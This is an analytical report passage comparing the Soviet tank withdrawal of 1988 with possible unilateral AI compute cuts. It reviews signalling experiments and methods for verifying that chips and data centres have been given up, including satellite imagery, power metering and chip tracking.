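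Khrushchev and Gorbachev each announced a large unilateral force cut, and each faced a revolt against communist rule in Eastern Europe within a year. Khrushchev sent in tanks, and Washington concluded that Moscow meant to keep its empire. When Gorbachev sent none, Washington began to conclude that Moscow was willing to let it go. The comparison is imperfect, since by 1989 the Soviet Union also had freer politics, a worse economy and a treaty with the United States that provided for inspections. It still suggests that what a state does with its remaining forces in a crisis can matter more than an earlier promise of cuts.

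The effect of the cuts on Western leaders cannot be separated from other influences. Bush succeeded Reagan six weeks after the speech, so we cannot compare the same president's views before the cuts and once they were well under way. Economic pressure lay behind several of Gorbachev's concessions, and an official who attributed one of them to the economy had reason to discount the others. Public enthusiasm after the speech also pushed Western governments towards negotiation, whatever their leaders privately believed.

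The cuts may have helped cause the events that later overshadowed them. In the same speech, Gorbachev said that every people should be free to choose its own system, and Soviet tanks began to leave Hungary in April 1989. East Europeans could reasonably have taken this as a sign that Moscow would not use force to save their governments. If it encouraged them to act, the cuts were partly responsible for what Bush learned in November.

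The limits of the withdrawal mattered too. The Soviet Union still had 27 divisions in Eastern Europe that autumn, more than enough to intervene. If they had already left, Western leaders would have learned much less from Gorbachev's decision not to intervene.

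## Experiments on how people judge conciliatory gestures

Historians can't rerun 1989 without the tank cuts to see whether Bush would have changed his mind anyway, but experimenters can run a small-scale version of that test. They describe the same situation to two groups of people, changing only the concession, and randomly assign people to each version. If the groups then answer differently, the concession is very probably the reason.

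Random assignment also avoids a selection problem in the historical record. A leader with a reputation for diplomacy may risk an offer only when he expects a warm reply. Many offers by such leaders would then succeed even if their reputation had no effect on the other side.

### Why results about threats may not apply to concessions

Most experiments on costly signals are about resolve, meaning a state's willingness to fight or carry out a threat. When Yoder and Haynes published their laboratory test of reassurance, they could name only two earlier experimental papers on the subject.

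A state that already intends to fight loses little by committing itself to fight, while a bluffing state would lose a lot by making the same commitment. Resolved states therefore have many ways to show their resolve. A security-seeking state that gives up tanks has a harder task, because it risks being exploited even though its intentions are good. Its rival must also work out which dispute the concession is about. Eisenhower, for example, could learn little about Berlin from Khrushchev's troop cut in 1960.

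### Playing the trust game for money

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the two-round trust game at Purdue University. They randomly assigned each player to be security-seeking or greedy in each game. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was security-seeking, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. In the second round, two security-seeking players who both cooperated got a dollar each, and a player who cooperated while their partner defected got nothing. The first round was worth between one-fifth and two times as much as the second. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and said how sure they were.

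As Kydd's theory predicts, a medium-sized first step worked best. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves came from security-seeking players, so cooperating revealed little. When the first round was worth twice the second, nearly 85% came from them, but many security-seeking players were too afraid to cooperate. Players' trust rose more after a partner had taken a bigger risk.

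But players cooperated much less than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes tested 18 combinations of trust and stakes. In 14 of them, every pair of security-seeking players should have cooperated in the second round. Averaged across the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40%, when the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second. At the highest level of trust, the best rate was 54%. At the lowest level of trust, 60–80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even with middling stakes. In theory, distrustful states can always find a first step that works, but these players often didn't take it.

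Excessive pessimism seems to be part of the reason. In conditions where security-seeking players would have done better on average by cooperating in the first round, 43% of them defected. In one high-trust condition, the defectors earned an average of 65 cents, when they could have expected 91 cents from cooperating. Defectors also learned less from a partner's cooperation. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. However, Yoder and Haynes could not assign pessimism at random, and some players may have defected because they disliked risk.

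The game was also easier than the problem NATO faced. Players knew exactly how likely their partner was to be security-seeking and how much each type would lose by each move, while Western governments had to guess both.

### Closing bases in the Arctic

Two survey experiments in the spring of 2021 more closely resembled the 1988 announcement. American adults read about a hypothetical tense rivalry with Russia in the Arctic in 2027. In the scenario, a new Russian leader announced that he was closing some of his bases there and hoped to find common ground. Respondents then said whether the United States should build more Arctic bases, keep the same number, or close some.

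The researchers randomly varied how many bases Russia closed and whether its leader had a reputation for preferring diplomacy (a dove) or military solutions (a hawk). In one experiment, with 2,186 respondents, the United States began with nine bases and Russia with seven. In the other, with 2,389 respondents, the United States began with seven and Russia with nine.

| Bases at the start | Bases Russia closes | Support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader is a dove |
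|---|---|---|---|
| US 9, Russia 7 | 1 | 37% | 16 points |
| US 9, Russia 7 | 5 | 45% | 12 points |
| US 7, Russia 9 | 1 | 18% | 3 points (not statistically significant) |
| US 7, Russia 9 | 7 | 44% | 6 points |

A larger concession raised support by 8 points when the United States started ahead and by 26 points when it started behind. In the second case, closing seven bases left Russia with two, compared with seven for the United States. Respondents therefore seem to have reacted to the new military balance as well as to what the concession revealed about Russian motives.

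The third row of the table supports this reading. Respondents were 31 points more likely to think the leader wanted peace if he was a dove, but hardly more willing to close American bases. Many people evidently thought he was sincere and still did not want to be weaker than Russia.

This row is also the closest to NATO's position in December 1988, since the Warsaw Pact would still have had far more tanks after the cuts. If Western voters thought about tanks as these respondents thought about bases, most would have opposed matching cuts even if they trusted Gorbachev. But the survey did not offer respondents the option Bush chose in May 1989, a treaty under which the stronger side would give up more.

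The researchers had expected a large concession to narrow the gap in perceived sincerity between a hawk and a dove, because people would doubt the hawk more to begin with. They found no clear evidence of this. When the United States started ahead, the dove's advantage was 31 points after a small concession and 28 after a large one.

Every respondent read about some concession, so the experiments measure the effect of a larger gesture compared with a smaller one, but not the effect of making a gesture at all.

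### Who changes their mind

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, studied how people's general views on foreign policy affect their response to reassurance. They ran two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart.

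The researchers interpret this as motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. That is plausible, but the beliefs of people who weigh evidence fairly can also diverge for a while. In the previous section's example, the INF Treaty widened the gap between the two officials' beliefs from 18 points to 37, though both treated it as equally strong evidence and neither was biased.

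Which explanation is right matters to a state trying to reassure its rival, because enough informative steps will persuade a fair-minded sceptic, while a motivated sceptic may find a new excuse to dismiss each one. Eisenhower's officials did this in 1956 when they decided that a smaller Soviet army would fight better.

### Experienced politicians and groups of advisers

Some of the best evidence about real decision-makers comes from a study of resolve. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved these politicians thought a state was, and the public responded to both as well. But the politicians varied widely in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy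 rather than their military or political experience.

Other experiments suggest that senders may expect too much from a costly signal. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reported a gap between how senders and receivers treat sunk costs. Quek later tested four kinds of cost. For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, people found a low-cost signal no more credible than a costless one, but a very costly signal much more credible. Only reducible costs, which the sender can partly recover by keeping its word, added credibility even when they were low.

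Quek defines these costs mainly by what happens if a state does or doesn't carry out a threat. If the pattern also holds for concessions, it would count against a strategy of many small steps such as GRIT. It would also matter for the 1988 speech, because Gorbachev was promising installments.

Leaders also rarely judge a rival alone. In a large experiment published in 2025, Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues compared individuals with small groups. The groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve and changed it less when they received new information. This study was also about resolve, but three group experiments that Kertzer and others published in 2022 are more relevant to concessions. They tested several biases, including reactive devaluation, in which people think less of an offer because an opponent made it. Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals,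 and more diverse groups did no better. A president therefore can't count on advisers to correct his bias against a rival's concession.

### GRIT in the laboratory

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested parts of GRIT from the 1970s onwards, mostly with students playing games like the trust game over many rounds. Their results broadly supported Osgood. Players cooperated more when a partner announced a cooperative move and then made it, and repeated conciliatory acts built trust. Keeping the ability to retaliate helped protect the conciliatory player from exploitation.

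In these experiments, unlike in the surveys, players could see whether a partner kept its word and respond in the next round. But a player who cooperates may only want to keep a profitable exchange going, so rising cooperation is weaker evidence of trust than a player's stated belief about the partner, which Yoder and Haynes measured directly. The student players also had no army of their own to worry about and no voters or generals to satisfy.

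### How far the results reach

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is that they use students and ordinary citizens, though this may matter less than it seems. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. In the Arctic surveys, respondents who resembled officials in age, sex, education, income and interest in politics reacted much like everyone else. But Yoder and Haynes cite an earlier comparison in which students and military officers made different choices and handled uncertainty differently. Officials can also read intelligence reports, and they have usually spent years forming a view of the rival.

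The effect of low stakes is harder to judge. In theory, multiplying every payoff in the trust game by a million doesn't change the choices of a player who cares only about the average payoff. But if students were too cautious when they could lose a dollar, a government that could lose a war might be even more cautious. Yoder and Haynes point out that policymakers might instead reason more carefully than students, in which case signals would work better than they did in the laboratory.

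Surveys also leave out most of what officials would know. Kertzer and several colleagues tested whether this matters by rerunning a range of experiments with scenarios that varied in realism. Telling people that a situation was hypothetical made no real difference, but adding detail weakened the effects. So a concession that stands out in a one-page story may have less influence on an official who is also reading about Soviet tank production and arms for Nicaragua.

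The surveys also end too soon to show how people's judgments change as a gesture is carried out. Respondents in the Arctic experiments learned that Russia was closing bases and gave their answer minutes later, like someone reading about the Soviet cuts in a newspaper on 8 December 1988, the day after Gorbachev announced them. The experiments include nothing like the wait for the tanks to leave, or the discovery that the best ones were going into storage.

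It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to other rivals. A 2024 experiment by Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek found signs of security-dilemma thinking among the public in the United States and especially in China. Asking people to consider the other side's point of view often made them favour escalation. The study did not test a concession, and none of the experiments described here involved AI.

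### Comparing the experiments with 1989

The experimental results fit the split among Western leaders in early 1989. Thatcher, Genscher and Scowcroft all had long experience of foreign affairs, and they disagreed about Gorbachev after seeing much the same evidence. The Knesset results suggest that such disagreements are normal and that more experience would not have removed them. Most American analysts soon accepted that the offer was sincere, while the administration waited to relax its defences. Similarly, some Arctic respondents believed the Russian leader but wanted to keep their bases.

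Scowcroft's reasoning fits the survey results less well. Respondents found an offer more convincing when the leader making it had a dovish reputation, but Scowcroft saw Gorbachev's peaceful image as part of the danger because he worried it would persuade the West to disarm. The surveys measured whether respondents thought the leader wanted peace, which would not have captured this fear.

The experiments are least helpful on whether sceptics eventually change their minds. Bush changed his within a year, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of *The Price of Peace*. But by then he had watched the Soviet Union let its allies' governments fall, a far larger concession than closing seven Arctic bases.

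## Technical evidence: which AI resources a rival could see being given up

A government imitating the Soviet tank withdrawal with AI would have to work out what its rival fears. The rival may fear that the government will train a model far better than any the rival has. It may also fear that the government will run huge numbers of copies of a capable model at once, for instance to search the rival's computer networks for weaknesses. Both fears are mainly about compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Trained models, know-how and people matter too, but they are harder to see.

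### What could stand in for the tanks

| Resource | Can an outsider see it go? | How long would rebuilding take? | Does losing it reduce what the rival fears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Inspectors can count them; satellites can't see them | Weeks of factory output for a large cluster | Yes, for both training and running models |
| Buildings and cooling | Usually, if the site is large | About 16 months to two years | Only if the chips don't move elsewhere |
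| Power supply | Partly | Very little time to reconnect, months to replace | Only while it is off |
| Model weights | No | Almost no time if a copy survives | Yes, but nobody can show that every copy is gone |
| Training methods | No | A state can't unlearn them | Very little |
| Skilled staff | Partly | Short if the same people return, years if not | Slowly |

Chips are the AI resource closest to the tanks in the Soviet cuts. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of linked chips, and a state that destroys its chips has to make or buy new ones. Moving a tank back from the border made it less dangerous to NATO, but a chip works as well in one province as in another. A state that only moves its chips has given up very little, so a rival would want to see them destroyed or locked up under supervision.

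A rival can watch a data centre more easily than its chips, but the owner can remove the chips before demolishing the building. Power equipment is often visible too. For example, the owner of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, put gas turbines for it just across the state border in Mississippi, according to *Colossus 2* (2026), an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI sites. Cutting off the power is a weaker signal than demolition because the owner can reconnect it.

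A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without training it again. A state could delete them in front of witnesses, but the witnesses couldn't know whether a copy existed elsewhere.

A state also cannot unlearn a training method, but it could promise not to use one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking such promises by reviewing the training done on monitored clusters. Staff are a little more visible. If a government disbanded a laboratory, its rival could interview the researchers or watch who employed them next. But the government could rehire them and regain their knowledge.

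### Checking that a cluster has gone

Much of the research on verification tackles the harder problem of finding out what a working data centre is doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) compares this with nuclear inspection. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but in a data centre they would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computing. Dismantling a cluster avoids this problem because a building without chips can't do either kind of computing.

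The rival still needs to know what was there before the cut, which American officials couldn't establish for the Soviet army in 1956. Satellite images can show part of this. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and images, then estimate each site's power from its cooling equipment. At Colossus 2 in September 2025, they counted 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts (MW).

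Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where the Chinese company Huawei has a large data centre, turning fans left coloured blurs in the images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used these blurs, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside to judge when each building began operating. After a shutdown, the fans would stop and the vapour would disappear. But the images can't show whether lorries leaving the site are taking chips to a scrapyard or to another data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats images as one of several methods.

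Electricity use is a useful second check. A large data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, so a sudden fall would be easy to notice. The rival would need the local utility's records or its own meter on the supply cable, and would need to account for any on-site generators.

Sales and supply records could then show whether the state was replacing its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that this is feasible because very few companies make the essential parts. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Customs records also expose some smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics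 of AI*.

None of these checks shows what happened to the old chips. For that, the state would have to let inspectors in. They would:

1. count and record the chips while the cluster was still running;
2. watch workers remove them, and count again;
3. watch the chips' destruction, or put them in a store under seals and cameras;
4. return to check that nobody had refilled the building.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas most other verification methods need years of research. Counting chips also exposes few secrets, because inspectors don't need to see models, data or code. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors or approved devices would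 continually verify that chips a state kept but switched off stayed off.

### Checking the clusters that remain

No state is likely to dismantle all its clusters, so a rival may also want to know what the remaining ones are doing. Measuring their power use is the best-tested way to find out. During training, chips typically alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls regularly.

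Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside a data centre could detect AI training from the rhythm of its power use. They tested it only on simulated data, where it detected at least 96% of the training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

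Researchers have tested sensors attached to individual chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a current probe distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also used measurements from Nvidia's H200 chips. These were small laboratory tests, not trials in a data centre with an uncooperative owner.

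Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from real chips and found that power alone puts only a loose limit on hidden work. The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work and compare the results. The two states would need to do this on a computer that neither could use to steal the other's secrets.

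Engineers have also proposed chips that could help verify where they are and how they are used. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since replies take longer from farther away. But it would sign its answers with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip to record its work or block forbidden tasks. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists basic parts of this design, including the secure processor, as still needing research.

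| Method | What it could show | Does it need the state's help? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large site has stopped working | No | In use |
| Sales and customs records | The state is buying replacements | Partly | In use, with large gaps |
| Electricity records | A site has stopped drawing power | Yes | Utilities already have them |
| Inspectors counting chips | How many chips left and where they went | Yes | Could start now |
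| Power sensors on chips | Remaining chips are training a model | Yes | Tested in laboratories |
| Power meter for a whole site | A remaining cluster is training a model | Yes | Tested for this purpose in simulation |
| Chips that report their location | Where the remaining chips are | Yes | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Chips that limit their own use | Remaining chips are following a rule | Yes | Design stage |

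Whistleblowers and interviews could supplement all of these methods. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider such programmes relatively simple and close to ready, but doubt anyone can say how well they would work, since that would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also warn that states will probably be able to get around the technical methods until much more research is done. A state that wants to reassure its rival soon would therefore do better to remove chips and let inspectors count them than to promise to use its chips only in certain ways.

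### How much one cluster is worth

If China dismantled Horinger or the United States dismantled Colossus 2, the lost computing power could be estimated in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that this measure relies on on-paper specifications and that most of its estimates have a range of about a factor of two.

The calculation uses these assumptions:

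- At the end of 2025, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, and 660,000 more from smuggling. Both figures come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the first by inference.
- Huawei's output for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000, brings China's total to about 2.7 million. This leaves out other chips that reached China in 2026.
- The same smuggling report implies a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 adds 23 million, and the United States has 72% of the result, or about 32 million. This leaves out chips that other companies made in 2026.
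- The state can claim all the output of Huawei or Nvidia until it has replaced the cluster.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Share of national compute | 3% | 3% |
| Chip output needed to replace it | 5 weeks of Huawei's | 2½ weeks of Nvidia's |
| Time to build a similar site | About two years | About 16 months |

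Uncertainty about smuggling alone means that Horinger's share could be from 2.2% to 3.4%. Replacing its chips may also take longer than five weeks, because Huawei has relied on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that it will use up the stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. At Nvidia's current output, that would be 230,000 H100-equivalents a year, and Huawei would need about four months to replace Horinger's chips.

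Replacement chips could be ready long before a new building. If the state left the building, power and cooling in place, it might need only about three months to install new servers, the time Epoch AI allows for a finished building at Horinger. Demolishing the site as well could add well over a year, unless the state had room in another data centre. For a single cluster, then, demolishing the building may do more than destroying the chips to make the cut hard to reverse.

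The Soviet Union withdrew about half of its tanks from Eastern Europe. A cut of that scale to China's compute would remove the equivalent of 17 clusters the size of Horinger, and Huawei would need about 19 months to replace the chips at its 2026 production rate. Nvidia could replace half of America's compute in eight or nine months.

### How quickly the sacrifice shrinks

A state that gives up a cluster today loses a smaller share of its future computing power than of its current computing power, because the rest of its stock keeps growing. World sales of AI computing power have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China's stock may grow more slowly, since Huawei's output alone would have increased it by a factor of only about 1.5 in 2026.

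More efficient training also matters because it lets a state do the same work with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training to keep getting more efficient but give no rate. The last column below assumes, purely for illustration, that the compute needed to train a given model halves every year.

| Years after dismantling Horinger | Its share of China's compute, if the stock grows 2.5 times a year | Its share, if the stock grows 1.5 times a year | H100-equivalents needed to do the same training |
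|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 81,000 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 40,500 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 20,000 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 10,000 |

As chips improve, a state needs fewer of them to replace computing capacity it has given up. Matching Horinger today would take about 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, with the second due in late 2028. If it does, and training needs a quarter as much compute by then, about 10,000 of the new chips could do the same work.

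The American example would become outdated just as fast. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site that matches today's record would have less than a third of the record computing power within a year. A rival could therefore learn something from seeing one cluster dismantled but gain little lasting safety. For more lasting safety, the state would also have to limit how fast it added new chips.

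### Hidden clusters

A rival can't tell how much a state has given up if it doesn't know how much is left. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that analysts could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was hiding them. A site of that size draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment that would look odd on an ordinary building. A site a tenth as large could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. If a state hid its sites, they write, nobody could rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes Horinger.

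The figure of 10,000 comes from one public analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the threshold depends on heat, and newer chips do more computing for the same heat. 10 MW supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Horinger and nearly 12,000 at Colossus 2. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation, which Colossus 2 uses. If that held for training, a 10 MW site could provide more than 60,000 H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of Horinger's compute.

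Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about how many chips China has. Epoch AI is 90% confident that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The difference between those two figures is 16 times Horinger's computing capacity. Smuggled chips are not necessarily at secret sites, and the Chinese authorities may know where many of them are. But an American official who saw China dismantle Horinger would know exactly what China had given up while knowing very little about a much larger stock of other chips.

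Because so few factories make AI chips, the verification researchers Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for the buildings that house them. The states would declare their existing chips at the start, and inspectors would follow every new one. If the tracking worked, a hidden stock could not grow and would become a smaller share of the total each year. However, more efficient training would let the same hidden chips train better models.

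*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that a state with small secret sites would still want to use its large, monitored clusters for the heaviest training, where inspectors might catch it. This argument is reasonable while leading models need very large clusters, but it is weaker for a state that only wants to match today's models in a few years.

### Spread-out training, rented chips and copied weights

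A state could also dismantle its best-known cluster and divide the work among smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, and that a ban on large training runs would encourage states to try. They suggest monitoring fairly small sites and limiting how fast chips can exchange data with the outside world. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a slow external connection, so they can answer users' questions, which involves sending only text, but can't efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could limit connections this way with minor changes to existing equipment.

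*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes through a data centre's connection to the outside world. This could provide evidence about declared clusters, but the proposal does not cover undeclared ones.

Renting is another problem because a cluster's owner may not be its user. In May 2026 the American AI company Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, which belongs to another company, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). At 276,000 H100-equivalents, the cluster is more than three times the size of Horinger. A state could dismantle clusters at home while its companies rented more abroad. Epoch AI notes that current American export controls generally permit Chinese customers to use chips in other countries, subject to some restrictions, and its estimates of smuggling do not count chips used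 this way.

Cloud companies could check who their customers are and report large users. But this needs cooperation from the countries where the chips are, and few plans have dealt with it in detail. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, two include identity checks on customers and one restricts access for states outside the agreement.

Dismantling a cluster also does not remove the models trained on it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a state could give up much of its training capacity and still run its best model on what remained. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping weights in a secure, closely monitored data centre and preventing them from leaving. This could work for a new model if inspectors were there from the start, but they could not know whether someone had copied an older model's weights before inspections began.

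### Chips with civilian uses

The same chips can be used to run a hospital's software or to plan a cyberattack. This affects both how a rival can check a cut and what the cut reveals about intentions. A state that dismantles a general-purpose cluster loses medical research and business income as well as military power. This loss may be very large but, unlike the loss of the Soviet tanks, may not hurt a greedy state much more than a security-seeking one.

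Researchers have tried to solve this by separating the uses. Baker and colleagues focus on checking what models, data and code a cluster uses, so that states can restrict dangerous work and keep the rest. Their approach depends on the technical methods that still need the most research. Scher and Thiergart also suggest developing chips that can run models but not train them. Like the slow external connection, this resembles taking tanks and bridging equipment out of a division and leaving its infantry. It would reassure a rival that feared a sudden advance in training much more than one that feared millions of copies of an existing model, because the remaining chips could still run those copies.

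## Possible AI gestures measured against the 1988 cuts

A government that wanted to reassure a rival about AI could destroy chips, close a data centre or stop training a model. Each would be a sacrifice, but Khrushchev's troop cuts showed that even a large sacrifice can fail to reassure a rival. The Soviet record suggests five tests of whether a gesture would be convincing.

### Five tests from the Soviet case

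1. The gesture answers the rival's main fear. Gorbachev offered to withdraw the tanks and bridging units that a surprise attack, NATO's main worry, would have needed. When Khrushchev cut his army in 1960, Washington was more worried about missiles.
2. A hostile state would find it dearer than a security-seeking one. Tanks near the West German border were worth most to a leader who wanted to attack. The old tanks that Arbatov suggested scrapping were worth little to anyone.
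3. Outsiders can watch it. Western officers saw tanks leave East Germany but could not follow them into the Soviet Union. In 1956 Washington did not know how large the Soviet army had been before the cut.
4. Undoing it is slow. The Soviet army kept the T-64s it withdrew in 1989, which made that part of the cut easy to reverse.
5. The sender stays safe if nobody responds. Bush took almost six months to answer with a proposal of his own, and during that time the Soviet army could still have defended the country.

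The 1988 cuts passed the tests of fear and safety easily and the other three only in part, so a gesture can be useful without fully passing all five. The last two tests also conflict, because the harder a concession is to undo, the longer the sender is bound by it if the rival takes advantage.

### How researchers have classified AI signals

An early attempt to apply signalling theory to AI came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) took Quek's four kinds of cost and gave examples of each:

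- tied hands: unilateral policy statements and public promises to test models
- sunk costs: licensing rules for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities
- installment costs: long-term checks on AI systems and tools to account for the chips in data centres
- reducible costs: investments in models whose workings people can interpret

One of the brief's examples from industry was Anthropic, which delayed releasing its Claude model until another company had put out a similar one.

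This classification helps show when a sender bears the burden of a signal, but it is less useful for telling a hostile state from a friendly one, because both would want most of the things on the list. A government planning an attack needs reliable, well-tested models as much as any other. Accounting for chips is the example closest to the Soviet cuts, if foreigners can see the accounts.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a harder case, in which the United States is about to build AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and a rival such as China might attack first to prevent this. The paper covers how Washington could show that it would not use such an advantage. Promises and sacrifices made today may mean little once AI has made the United States far stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. American aims may also change as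 American power grows, which they call the type shift problem.

They conclude that simply spending money would hardly help, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose avoiding a Chinese attack is worth 10 to any American government, and an aggressive one would gain another 40 later by dominating China. Without a gesture, there is an even chance that China attacks first and America gets nothing. The table assumes each gesture would persuade China not to attack.

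| What America does | Value to a restrained government | Value to an aggressive government |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no gesture | 5 | 25 |
| Burns money worth 4 | 6 | 46 |
| Destroys chips worth 4, which cuts its chance of being able to dominate China to one in four | 6 | 16 |
| Deposits 45 abroad, to be lost if it attacks | 10 | 10 |

A restrained government and an unrestrained one would both burn the money, so China would learn nothing from it. Only the restrained government would destroy the chips or pay the deposit.

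Patell and Guest mostly assume that America gets its advantage whatever it gives up, so they concentrate on measures like the deposit. But destroying chips could make that advantage less likely, much as withdrawing tanks made an attack on West Germany less likely to succeed. With these numbers, an aggressive government would refuse to destroy chips only if doing so lowered its chance of domination below about 48%. Giving up one cluster with 3% of the country's compute would not lower it nearly that far.

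### Six gestures compared

Three of the gestures below are adapted from published proposals, nearly all of which involve both countries acting together. Closing a single training site, disbanding a cyber unit and publishing model weights are illustrations for comparison with the 1988 cuts. Stopping one training run and capping all training are listed separately because their results on the tests differ.

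| Gesture | Answers the main fear? | Dearer for a hostile state? | Can outsiders watch? | Slow to undo? | Safe if nobody responds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank withdrawal | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Destroying chips before witnesses | If the share is large | If the chips are modern | Yes | Weeks for one cluster, many months for half the stock | Yes, if the share is modest |
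| Closing a training site under inspection | Very little | Slightly | Yes | A year or more if the state demolishes it | Yes |
| Stopping a training run | For a while | Yes | Hardly | No | If the sender is ahead |
| Capping compute for training | Yes | Yes | Only with access to data centres | No | Less so each month |
| Disbanding an offensive cyber AI unit | Yes, for cyberattacks | Yes | Hardly | No | Yes |
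| Putting chips under foreign monitoring | Partly | If the monitors can disable them | Yes | If the chips are abroad | Mostly |
| Publishing model weights | Fear of being left behind | Only for the leading state | Yes | Impossible to undo | Not from misuse |

In 1988 NATO's greatest fear was of Soviet tanks, which were large and had to be withdrawn by train, so NATO could see them leave. With AI, a rival may worry most about a secret model or a team of hackers, which are also the hardest threats for it to see.

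### Destroying chips and closing sites

The blog post *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the owners, and countries would check on one another. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, would gather chips into declared data centres under international verification. Inspectors could then check that the chips were off, and the chips would be easier to destroy if a country kept breaking the treaty.

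A state could unilaterally destroy some of its chips in front of witnesses, and if the cut were modest, the rival would not need to know exactly how many chips there were. Suppose a state hides 5% of its chips and destroys 90% of the chips it has declared. It keeps 14.5% of its original stock, which is 45% more than the 10% the rival expected. If it destroys only 10% of its declared chips, it keeps 90.5% instead of 90%, so the hidden chips barely affect the result.

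The sender's main temptation would be to destroy chips it was about to replace anyway, as Arbatov suggested doing with old tanks. Inspectors could reduce this problem by choosing which chips to destroy from a working cluster, since they would need to count the chips there in any case.

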